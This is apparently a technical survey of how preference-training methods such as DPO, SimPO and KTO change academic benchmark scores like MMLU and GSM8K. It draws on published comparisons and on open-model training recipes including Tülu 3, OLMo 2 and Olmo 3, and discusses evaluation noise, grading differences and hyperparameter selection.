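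Even datasets with identical prompts can give different results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts and the starting model fixed and varied only the rule for choosing which two answers to compare. Scores on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat changed with the rule. The two UltraFeedback rows from Ivison and colleagues are a smaller example. They share their prompts, but their scores differ by 1.7 points on both truthfulness and instruction following, and by 0.3 points on MMLU.

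Testing the effect of prompt coverage would therefore require datasets that differ only in the subjects of their prompts, with equal sizes, answers from the same models, and preferences from the same judge. None of the comparisons between whole datasets comes close to this. Ivison and colleagues trained separately on parts of UltraFeedback, and these comparisons come closer because the same pool of models wrote the answers and GPT-4 rated all of them.

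## Comparisons of training methods on the same preference data

Since DPO appeared in 2023, researchers have proposed many alternatives to it. They typically train on UltraFeedback, compare chat scores, and add academic tests to check that the model has not lost other abilities. In these comparisons, the methods differ widely in chat quality, but their differences on MMLU are small and inconsistent. Changing the chat dataset also has little effect, usually moving MMLU by about a point or less.

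### InstructGPT's losses and the first remedy

Concern about such losses goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with SFT and then with PPO on human preferences. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including SQuAD and DROP (both reading comprehension), HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The team did not test MMLU, and a comparison with GPT-3 does not separate the effects of SFT and PPO.

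Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining updates into PPO, which adds a third term to the objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The new term rewards the model for continuing to predict text from the pretraining collection $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Adding the term removed most of the drops in benchmark scores without making people like the answers less. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well.

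This remedy protects abilities the model already has, but it would not make chat preferences teach new facts. DPO has no such term, but some later methods include a related one. They train the model to imitate the chosen answer as well as to prefer it.

### SimPO and eight other methods

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, published the comparison that several later papers follow. Their own method, SimPO, drops the frozen starting model from the DPO loss and uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) instead of the total:

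$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. Averaging over tokens removes an incentive to favour long answers.

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compares SimPO with DPO and seven other methods. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of widening it indefinitely, R-DPO corrects for answer length, and KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO add a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer.

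Two of the four starting models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after SFT on UltraChat. The team then trained these two on UltraFeedback. The other two were the instruction-tuned versions released by Mistral and Meta. Each of these generated five new answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the team used a scoring model to pick the best and worst.

Across nine methods and four models, MMLU scores fell in 25 of 36 results and rose in 11, with an average change of −0.3 points. Only two gains exceeded the 0.6 points that chance could plausibly produce. Both were on the Mistral model trained on UltraChat, where KTO raised the score by 0.8 points and ORPO by 3.1. On the other three models, ORPO's changes ranged from −0.65 to +0.03 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the models largely keep their knowledge, with a small loss.

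Chat scores changed far more than MMLU scores. On the same Mistral model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, from 8.4% to 15.1%, and SimPO raised it to 21.5%. DPO lowered MMLU by 1.6 points and SimPO lowered it by 0.9.

By contrast, DPO raised ARC-Challenge scores on all four models, by 1.8 to 4.3 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback may contain prompts similar to those in ARC-Challenge. The difference in grading may also explain the gains, because preference training changes the probabilities of full answers, which count towards the ARC-Challenge score but not the MMLU score.

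TruthfulQA rose by as much as 16 points, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, found 747 of the benchmark's 817 questions in a widely used version of UltraFeedback. One of their own models scored 44.8% on the 241 questions absent from their training pool and 43.3% on the full set, so memorization does not explain its whole score.

The largest losses were on GSM8K, where DPO lowered the instruction-tuned Llama model's score from 68.7% to 49.8%. On the two Llama models, the four methods with an SFT term changed GSM8K scores by between −4.1 and +3.7 points, while the five without one lowered them by 7 to 25 points. There was a slight sign of the same pattern on MMLU, with average losses of 0.3 points with the term and 0.6 without. The SFT term seems to work like InstructGPT's remedy, but the GSM8K pattern did not hold in later tests.

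### A second study of Mistral

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks. They started with Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat and trained it with each method on UltraFeedback. All four methods lowered the MMLU score, from 60.92% to between 59.14% and 59.88%.

KTO did best on every academic benchmark except MMLU, where it lost 1.4 points. In the SimPO comparison, KTO gained 0.8 points on MMLU with the same base model and data. The ranking of methods on MMLU therefore differed between the two teams' experiments, even under closely matched conditions.

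Saeidi and colleagues also applied the four methods directly to the pretrained Mistral model, without SFT. The resulting models scored between 62.31% and 63.14% on MMLU, above the SFT model's 60.92%. They describe this as an improvement, but their MMLU table doesn't include the pretrained model these runs started from. SFT may have lowered the score, with preference training adding nothing. Skipping SFT also hurt chat quality. DPO had the highest MMLU score of the four, but on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that a judge model grades out of 10, it scored 4.92 without SFT and 6.75 with it.

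### Results from newer methods

Four newer methods try to make better use of each preference pair.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose MixDPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. MixDPO first applies DPO to pairs whose two answers have clearly different ratings, from the easiest to the hardest. It then applies SFT to the chosen answers in the 7,387 pairs with nearly equal ratings.

DPO's updates weaken during training, which *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to counteract. DPO weights each pair's update by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is how far training has widened the gap between the two answers. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap grows. LSC-DPO keeps adjusting $\beta$ to hold the weight near 0.4.

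Kim and Lee's MAPES trains four small add-on modules, one for each quality that GPT-4 rated in UltraFeedback. It then merges them and trains the result again with DPO.

*MaPPO* (2025) describes a fourth method, which uses reward scores to adjust how hard training pushes down the rejected answer. The method improved chat scores on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but the paper reports only that performance held steady on six academic benchmarks. The academic tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, according to a thesis that includes this work (Lan, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*).

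The table below gives changes in percentage points from each study's starting model. The "new method" is SimPO, MixDPO, LSC-DPO or MAPES, depending on the paper.

| Study | Starting model | MMLU before | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, new method | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, SFT | 60.10 | −1.62 | −0.89 | −6.37 | −5.92 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SFT | 64.88 | −0.57 | −0.88 | −7.65 | −14.78 |
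| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.40 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.16 | −5.24 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 67.06 | −0.18 | −1.43 | −18.88 | −17.97 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, SFT | 60.92 | −1.04 | – | – | – |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, SFT | 59.77 | −2.20 | −0.04 | −8.00 | 0.00 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SFT | 63.78 | −0.41 | −0.58 | +5.00 | +6.50 |
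| Qu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SFT | 62.54 | +0.61 | +0.48 | +5.77 | +4.78 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, SFT | 75.99 | +0.55 | +0.51 | +2.28 | +2.35 |
| Kim and Lee | Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | – | – | – | +5.16 | −1.06 |
| Kim and Lee | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | – | – | – | +17.28 | +22.59 |
| Kim and Lee | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | – | – | – | +2.58 | +0.38 |
| Kim and Lee | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | – | – | – | +3.87 | +5.84 |

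On every Llama and Qwen model with an MMLU score, the new method scored slightly below DPO on MMLU but beat it on AlpacaEval 2. On the Llama model, for example, LSC-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO, but scored 63.02% on MMLU, compared with 63.15% for DPO. Across all 11 methods that Qu and colleagues ran on Llama, the MMLU change ranged from −0.13 to +0.61.

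The Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat shows the clearest loss. Two teams separately trained it with DPO, and its MMLU score fell by 1.6 points in one case and 1.0 in the other. The MixDPO paper reports a 2.2-point loss, but Pang and colleagues retested models that the SimPO team had released, so this is not a third training run. MixDPO avoided the loss, which again suggests that SFT on chosen answers protects MMLU scores. But CPO also has an SFT term, and it lost 1.65 points in the same evaluation.

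Two teams fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same SFT data and then ran DPO on the same preference data. DPO lowered the MMLU score by 0.57 points for one team and raised it by 0.61 for the other. Chance differences between training runs could account for most of this gap.

### The same models, opposite results on GSM8K

The retest of the SimPO team's models also shows how much a GSM8K score depends on the way evaluators run the test. These are the scores of the Llama 3 8B models in the two evaluations:

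| Training | MMLU, original | MMLU, retest | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 64.88 | 63.78 | 46.32 | 47.50 |
| DPO | 64.31 | 63.37 | 38.67 | 52.50 |
| CPO | 64.98 | 63.77 | 46.93 | 54.50 |
| KTO | 64.42 | 63.36 | 38.97 | 55.50 |
| SimPO | 64.00 | 63.11 | 31.54 | 51.50 |

The MMLU changes are nearly the same in both evaluations, but GSM8K falls in the first (by 7.7 points after DPO and 14.8 after SimPO) and rises in the second (by 5.0 and 4.0). All the GSM8K scores in the second evaluation are multiples of 0.5, so Pang and colleagues probably used a sample of 200 questions. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too small to explain a 20-point difference for the same SimPO model.

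Meng and colleagues suspected that their GSM8K losses might come partly from testing models with the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates a user's request from the model's answer. Qu and colleagues found that DPO, KTO and SimPO all raised GSM8K scores in their own training runs, and they report highly similar results from testing the released SimPO models. This adds support for a difference in grading as an explanation for the losses.

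Their results also differ from the earlier pattern, in which the SFT term seemed to help. On Llama, ORPO and SLiC-HF, which both include the term, lost 4.9 and 2.7 points on GSM8K, while DPO, which does not, gained 5.8. On Qwen3, ORPO lost 14.7 points. The SFT term may have helped in the original evaluation by preserving an answer format needed for grading.

Changes in answer format can also raise scores. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 17 points on GSM8K with DPO and 23 with MAPES, and Kim and Lee attribute part of their method's gain to the model following the expected format more reliably. A large change on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better or worse at mathematics. Option scoring avoids most of this problem on MMLU.

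### PPO against DPO

All the methods in these tables learn from a fixed set of answers. PPO instead lets the model correct its own mistakes, so it might transfer better. Ivison and colleagues tested this by training the same starting model with PPO and DPO on the same preference data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning and 0.1 lower on MMLU.

A difference of 0.1 is well within the noise, so PPO gave no visible advantage on knowledge. Practice on its own answers could plausibly help a model on the reasoning tests, which require working through steps, without adding any facts. The SimPO comparison also suggests that such practice adds little knowledge. Its instruction-tuned models trained on pairs of answers they had written themselves, and DPO changed their MMLU scores by less than 0.2 points.

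### How settings affect the comparison

A method can also look weak because researchers ran it with poor settings. When Qu and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO, its length-controlled win rate was 19.2% with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 8.7% with $\beta$ at 0.1. That 10.5-point difference is three times LSC-DPO's advantage over well-tuned DPO.

Mahadik and colleagues measured such effects more systematically in Qwen3 models. They trained each of five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the same nine combinations of learning rate ($1 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$) and $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and added learning rates where a model seemed to need them. They then ranked the combinations on four chat tests and on seven tests with fixed answers or rules, such as GPQA, GSM8K and IFEval.

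The table shows the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of tests of the same kind, after training on the Olmo 3 preference data. The correlation measures whether two tests agreed on the best settings. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when unrelated and −1 when reversed.

| Qwen3 size | Agreement among chat tests | Agreement among fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
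| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Settings that score well on one chat test mostly score well on the others, but this is hardly true of the fixed tests. Some disagreement among the fixed tests is natural because they measure different abilities, from science knowledge to following format rules. Still, it means no setting was best for academic ability in general, and settings that help on GSM8K may do poorly on GPQA.

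The team repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback and again found that chat tests agreed more than fixed tests. The best combination for the Olmo 3 data, judged by all 11 tests together, was also the best on UltraFeedback for the 0.6-billion-parameter model but the worst for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

This matters for the tables in the methods papers because the researchers judge success mainly by chat scores. The settings in Qu and colleagues' main results also scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 in their sensitivity tests, although the team had first narrowed the range on other data. A half-point change in MMLU may therefore reflect whichever setting scored best on chat rather than a general property of the method. New methods can also get a more thorough hyperparameter search. Meng and colleagues list ranges that allow 48 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$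 for SimPO but only 12 combinations for DPO.

Kim and Lee chose the learning rate with the lowest loss on 2,000 preference pairs held out from training. This is fairer than choosing by test scores, but Mahadik and colleagues found that held-out loss is a poor guide to which setting will test best. On average, the setting with the lowest loss fell about halfway between the best and the worst on fixed tests, and did slightly worse than that on chat tests.

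Even on the chat benchmarks used for tuning, the ranking of models can reverse between evaluations. Qu and colleagues retested the SimPO team's Llama models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. Pang and colleagues used the same judge and the same version of the test, but in their results the DPO model scored far higher than the SFT model.

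### Error bars and failed runs

Few of these papers give error bars for academic tests, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. They studied a known weakness of DPO, which can lower the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Their remedy, reward calibration, rebalances the updates so that training makes the rejected answer less likely without doing the same to the chosen one.

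Five of the seven Mistral models without calibration scored between 30.1% and 30.4% on MMLU-Pro, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the choice among these five methods made no measurable difference. The other two, trained with DPO and DDRO, scored 11.66%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With calibration, both scored about 30.3%.

This apparent gain of nearly 19 points came from repairing failed runs, not from adding knowledge beyond what the other methods had kept. The two failed models had identical scores on MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and a third test, which suggests that they could no longer tell the answer options apart. The DPO model still solved 37.6% of GSM8K, about as much as the models that had not failed, so its problem may have been limited to scoring answer options. Chen and colleagues do not list the starting model's score, so it is unclear from this comparison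 whether the models that had not failed gained or lost.

Their error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. Kim and Lee averaged over three runs, but their knowledge test was GPQA, on which all their models scored between 21% and 29%. Guessing gives 25%, and the standard error is about 2 points, so these scores are weak evidence about changes in knowledge.

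None of these papers reports choosing settings to maximize MMLU, so their results show what happens to MMLU when developers tune for chat, as they usually do. The results leave open how much a method could raise scores if it were tuned for knowledge tests.

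## Scores before and after the preference stage in full training recipes

The strongest evidence that preference training can raise MMLU scores comes from the scores developers publish for each stage of a full training recipe. These developers usually choose preference data to improve many abilities, not only chat. Of 13 open models with such scores, seven gained between 1.9 and 4.4 points on MMLU in the preference stage, and the other six changed by less than half a point.

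### Thirteen open models

The Allen Institute for AI led the work on all 13 models, which belong to four families. The models share much of their data and test software, so they are not 13 independent pieces of evidence. Lambert and colleagues built the three Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes four models that the institute pretrained itself and then put through an adapted Tülu 3 recipe. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. Two of the three kinds of *Olmo 3* model went through a preference stage: Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which first write out long reasoning.

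In every case the preference stage used DPO, and all the MMLU scores below come from written-answer scoring.

| Model | MMLU, SFT | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, RLVR | MATH, SFT | MATH, DPO | MATH, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.4 | 39.9 | 40.0 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
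| OLMo 2 7B | 61.1 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 68.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMoE, September 2024 | 54.3 | 54.6 | – | 8.2 | 8.2 | – |
| OLMoE, January 2025 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
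| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |

Written answers can vary from one test run to the next. The *Olmo 3* team tested 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, 0.25 on MATH and 1.48 on GPQA. Chance in the training run and the choice of questions already contribute about 0.31 points to a change in MMLU. Adding the test-run variation of both scores gives

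$$\sqrt{0.31^2 + 0.22^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.44$$

so a change of more than about 0.9 points is unlikely to be chance. All seven gains are at least twice that size, and none of the other six changes comes close to it.

Improvement in mathematics does not explain the MMLU gains, although MMLU includes several mathematics subjects. The preference stage raised OLMo 2 13B's MATH score by 5.7 points and left its MMLU score unchanged. Tülu 3 405B gained 2.2 points on MMLU but lost 3.5 on MATH.

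GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, rose more than MMLU on the two Olmo 3 Instruct models:

| Model | GPQA, SFT | GPQA, DPO | GPQA, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 |

The scores of the 7-billion-parameter models are averages over three test runs, which reduces the test-run error of a difference to about 1.2 points, far less than the Instruct model's gain of 7.9. GPQA's small number of questions adds further error, but there was a similar gain of 6.6 points at 32 billion parameters, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Olmo 3 team looked at GPQA scores during development, whereas the Tülu 3 team left GPQA aside until the end. The result is therefore weaker evidence of transfer to an unseen test than it would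 have been for Tülu 3.

### A second evaluation of two models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) retested the released Tülu 3 8B models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They measured 66.1% on MMLU after SFT and 69.8% after DPO, a gain of 3.7 points, compared with the 2.8 points that Lambert and colleagues reported. The models were the same, so the extra 0.9 points must come from how the two teams ran the test.

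For OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues report a fall from 61.1% to 60.8% after the preference stage, whereas Geng and colleagues report a rise from 61.4% to 61.9% with the same preference data. Both changes are within the noise. The second evaluation thus confirms a clear gain for Tülu 3 8B and little or no gain for OLMo 2 7B.

### Broad recipes without a gain

Walsh and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 procedure to build broad preference datasets for OLMo 2, with 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B model. For each dataset, 20 language models supplied the answers and GPT-4o rated them. Preference training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 10.2% to 27.9% for the 7B model and from 11.5% to 38.3% for the 13B model, but both models' MMLU scores stayed the same.

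The smallest and largest OLMo 2 models did gain, by 3.5 and 1.9 points, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Both used a revised SFT dataset. The team removed instructions that mention a date cutoff. For two sets of synthetic mathematics problems, it kept only the problems where most of five attempted solutions agreed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team also applied these filters to the chosen answers in the preference data.

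The 32-billion-parameter model was also trained with a higher DPO learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is twice the rate for the 7-billion model and two and a half times the rate for the 13-billion one. Any of these differences could have produced the gain.

OLMoE allows a rough comparison of chat data with a broader recipe. For the September 2024 model, Muennighoff and colleagues used 60,800 UltraFeedback pairs in the preference stage. MMLU rose from 51.4% to 51.9% in their original evaluation and from 54.3% to 54.6% under the Tülu 3 test settings. For the January 2025 model, they switched to the Tülu 3 recipe, and MMLU fell from 55.3% to 54.9% during the preference stage.

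With the broader recipe, the January model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose by 13.7 points in the preference stage, compared with 1.1 points for the September model. The two models also differed in the last phase of pretraining and in SFT, so the preference data may not explain the whole difference. Still, training on a broad preference dataset did not raise the January model's MMLU score.

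In the same study, the MMLU score of an older model, OLMo 7B, fell from 54.2% to 52.8% after DPO. Its GSM8K score fell from 25.0% to 9.0%, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 35.7% to 16.6%. Losses of that size on several kinds of task look more like a general disruption of the model's answers than forgotten facts.

### Olmo 3 Think and the effect of RLVR

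Preference training left MMLU scores unchanged on both Olmo 3 Think models, but the 7-billion-parameter model then gained 3.0 points from RLVR. Preference training might have prepared the model for that gain without raising the score itself. *Olmo 3* tested this by running 1,000 steps of RLVR from both the SFT model and the DPO model.

| Training of Olmo 3 Think 7B | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.9 | 45.8 |
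| SFT and DPO | 74.8 | 48.6 |
| SFT and RLVR | 77.4 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 77.9 | 50.2 |

These scores come from single test runs. The model that went through DPO scored half a point higher on MMLU, which is within the noise, so the preference stage did not measurably raise the final MMLU score. The same model scored 7.5 points higher on GPQA, but that gap probably overstates the benefit, because the released Think model, which also went through DPO and RLVR, averaged only 46.2% over three runs.

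The RLVR data included college-level exam questions in many subjects, with reference answers by experts. The Think models' data had 7,129 prompts from this collection, and the Instruct models' data had 12,234. These prompts are closer to MMLU than most preference data and could have raised the 7-billion-parameter Think model's score, but RLVR left the smaller Instruct model's MMLU score unchanged and lowered the larger one's by 1.0 point. The 32-billion-parameter Think model gained only 0.2 points. It reached 86.4% after the team extended RLVR from 750 to 2,300 steps.

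### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. OpenAI tested the pretrained GPT-4 and the version that had gone through post-training (all training after pretraining) on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. It calls the second version the RLHF model, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

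Scores on individual exams moved much further, and in both directions:

| Exam | Pretrained model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| GRE, verbal | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| SAT, writing | 90.9 | 84.1 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| AP Biology | 98.3 | 96.7 |

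Most of these differences amount to a few questions. The two GRE quantitative scores, for example, correspond to 23 and 27 correct answers out of 40. The average is more reliable, and OpenAI concluded from it that post-training does not substantially change the pretrained model's abilities.

OpenAI gave no score for the model just before the preference stage, so the effect of that stage alone is unknown.

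### What the preference prompts contain

The Olmo 3 Instruct recipe is one of the clearest cases of a gain, and its developers list the source of every prompt. The preference dataset has 259,922 prompts:

| Category | Main contents | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | WildChat (real user conversations); requests with checkable constraints | 72,465 | 27.9% |
| Coding | Python problems and other programming tasks | 41,647 | 16.0% |
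| Science | OpenThoughts3 science questions; tasks on scientific papers | 35,008 | 13.5% |
| Mathematics | Competition-style, algebra and grade-school problems | 27,089 | 10.4% |
| Safety | Harmful requests and attempts to get around refusals | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| UltraFeedback and Daring Anteater | General prompts and instructions | 23,181 | 8.9% |
| Other tasks | FLAN; questions about tables | 17,338 | 6.7% |
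| Longer conversations | Synthetic exchanges with several turns | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Multilingual | Aya, a collection of instructions in many languages | 6,523 | 2.5% |

UltraFeedback, which is the whole preference dataset in many method comparisons, supplies less than a tenth of the prompts here. Coding, science and mathematics prompts together make up 40%. Tülu 3 is similarly broad. Its pool of about 425,000 preference prompts includes 100,000 from WildChat, roughly 64,000 on safety and 36,000 that Lambert and colleagues classed as knowledge recall. Each model used only part of this pool.

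The categories still do not show how well the prompts cover MMLU's 57 subjects. No category is devoted to law, history or medicine, although the chat conversations and the FLAN tasks may include all three. The *Olmo 3* team took most of the prompts from its SFT data, so the model had already trained on the same kinds of questions, and the preference stage introduced few new subjects.

Copied test questions probably don't explain the gains, because the team removed any prompt that shared at least half of the eight-token sequences in one of its test questions. This catches close copies but could miss reworded questions.

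### Several possible causes at once

A change in score between two stages is the combined effect of everything the developers did between them. In these recipes, the prompts covered more than chat, strong models wrote many of the chosen answers, and those answers were often longer than the rejected ones. The developers also tried several versions and kept the one they judged best. Any of these could raise an MMLU score, and the published scores do not separate their effects.

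Broad coverage in the preference data was not enough to raise scores. OLMo 2 7B and 13B, the January 2025 OLMoE and both Olmo 3 Think models all had it and did not gain. The Think models are the closest comparison to the Instruct models because the 200,000 Think prompts came largely from the same sources. Of those prompts, 10.6% were on science, 11.7% on coding and 9.7% on mathematics. Coverage may have contributed to the Instruct models' gains, but some other factor must have determined whether scores rose.

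The Olmo 3 Instruct model's gain on MMLU may also come from correct facts in the chosen answers. Many of these answers were written by Qwen3 32B, which scores 85.8% on MMLU without long reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 67.1% before DPO, so it could have learned from the stronger model's answers. However, the Think models also trained on answers by Qwen3 32B, in its reasoning mode, and their MMLU scores did not rise.

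An experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests that preference training can raise MMLU scores even when the chosen answers don't come from a more knowledgeable model. They kept the prompts and starting model of Tülu 3 8B but replaced the answers. The chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 62.9% on MMLU, and the rejected ones came from a 1-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's score from 66.1% to 68.8%, about three-quarters of the gain from the original pairs.

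Longer answers can raise a score under written-answer scoring because they give the model more room to reason. In about a fifth of the unfiltered Olmo 3 pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. Models trained with this limit wrote shorter answers and scored lower on MATH after the preference stage than models trained without it. Length therefore probably accounts for some of the large gains on mathematics, but its effect on MMLU is less certain.

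The gains may also depend on how much the SFT stage had left to recover. Meta trained its own Instruct models from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models that Lambert and colleagues used, and these scored higher on MMLU than Tülu 3 did after SFT:

| Size | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 65.9 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| 70B | 78.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| 405B | 84.4 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

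DPO closed 53% to 69% of the gap. Meta's post-training may have taught its models more facts, but a simpler explanation is that the pretrained models already had most of the knowledge and Tülu 3's SFT stage did not bring all of it out in written answers.

Olmo 3 Instruct 7B supports this explanation more directly. Its SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, which scored 74.9% on MMLU with long reasoning. After further SFT taught the model to answer directly, it scored 67.1%, and DPO raised that to 69.1%. The model may have forgotten some facts during the extra SFT, but shorter reasoning more likely explains most of the drop. DPO could therefore have raised the score by improving the short answers without teaching the model anything new. The Think models had no such drop before the preference stage, which may be why their scores stayed flat.

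Selection also affects the scores, because the developers used MMLU as one of the tests that guided their choices. The *Olmo 3* team varied the learning rate and the number of pairs, and compared nine hand-made mixtures of prompts. Walsh and colleagues tried several learning rates, and up to four random seeds with the final settings. If ten versions were equally good and their MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.33 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about half a point better than the average.

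Luck in choosing among versions is thus too small to explain gains of two to four points, especially since the teams judged versions on many tests together. The OLMo 2 team also used test scores to tune its SFT stage, which would tend to raise the score before the preference stage too. A more serious problem is that developers mostly publish the recipes they decide to keep. Broad preference datasets may therefore raise MMLU less often than the seven gains in 13 models suggest.

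## What a higher MMLU score shows about knowledge

A language model can gain points on MMLU by learning new facts, by getting better at producing facts it had already stored, or by reasoning better and stating its answer in a form the grading program recognizes. For example, three models could be marked wrong for different reasons on a question about which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy. The first may never have stored the answer. The second may have stored it but usually name the wrong vitamin. The third may reason correctly to vitamin C but end without giving a letter.

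Most of the evidence suggests that when MMLU scores rise after preference training, the rise does not come mainly from the model learning new facts. Preference training has often raised scores by several points with little change in unaided recall, and the size of the gain depends on how evaluators ask the questions.

### PopQA scores at each training stage

PopQA questions have short factual answers and are not multiple choice. Lambert and colleagues give the model 15 solved questions as earlier turns of a conversation, and the model then answers a new question without writing out any reasoning. The table combines their scores with those from Geng and colleagues' retests of two models and those for the Instruct models from *Olmo 3*.

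| Model | MMLU change, preference stage | PopQA, SFT | PopQA, DPO | PopQA, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +2.8 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, retest | +3.7 | 29.6 | 30.3 | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | +4.4 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | +2.2 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, retest | +0.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | +2.0 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
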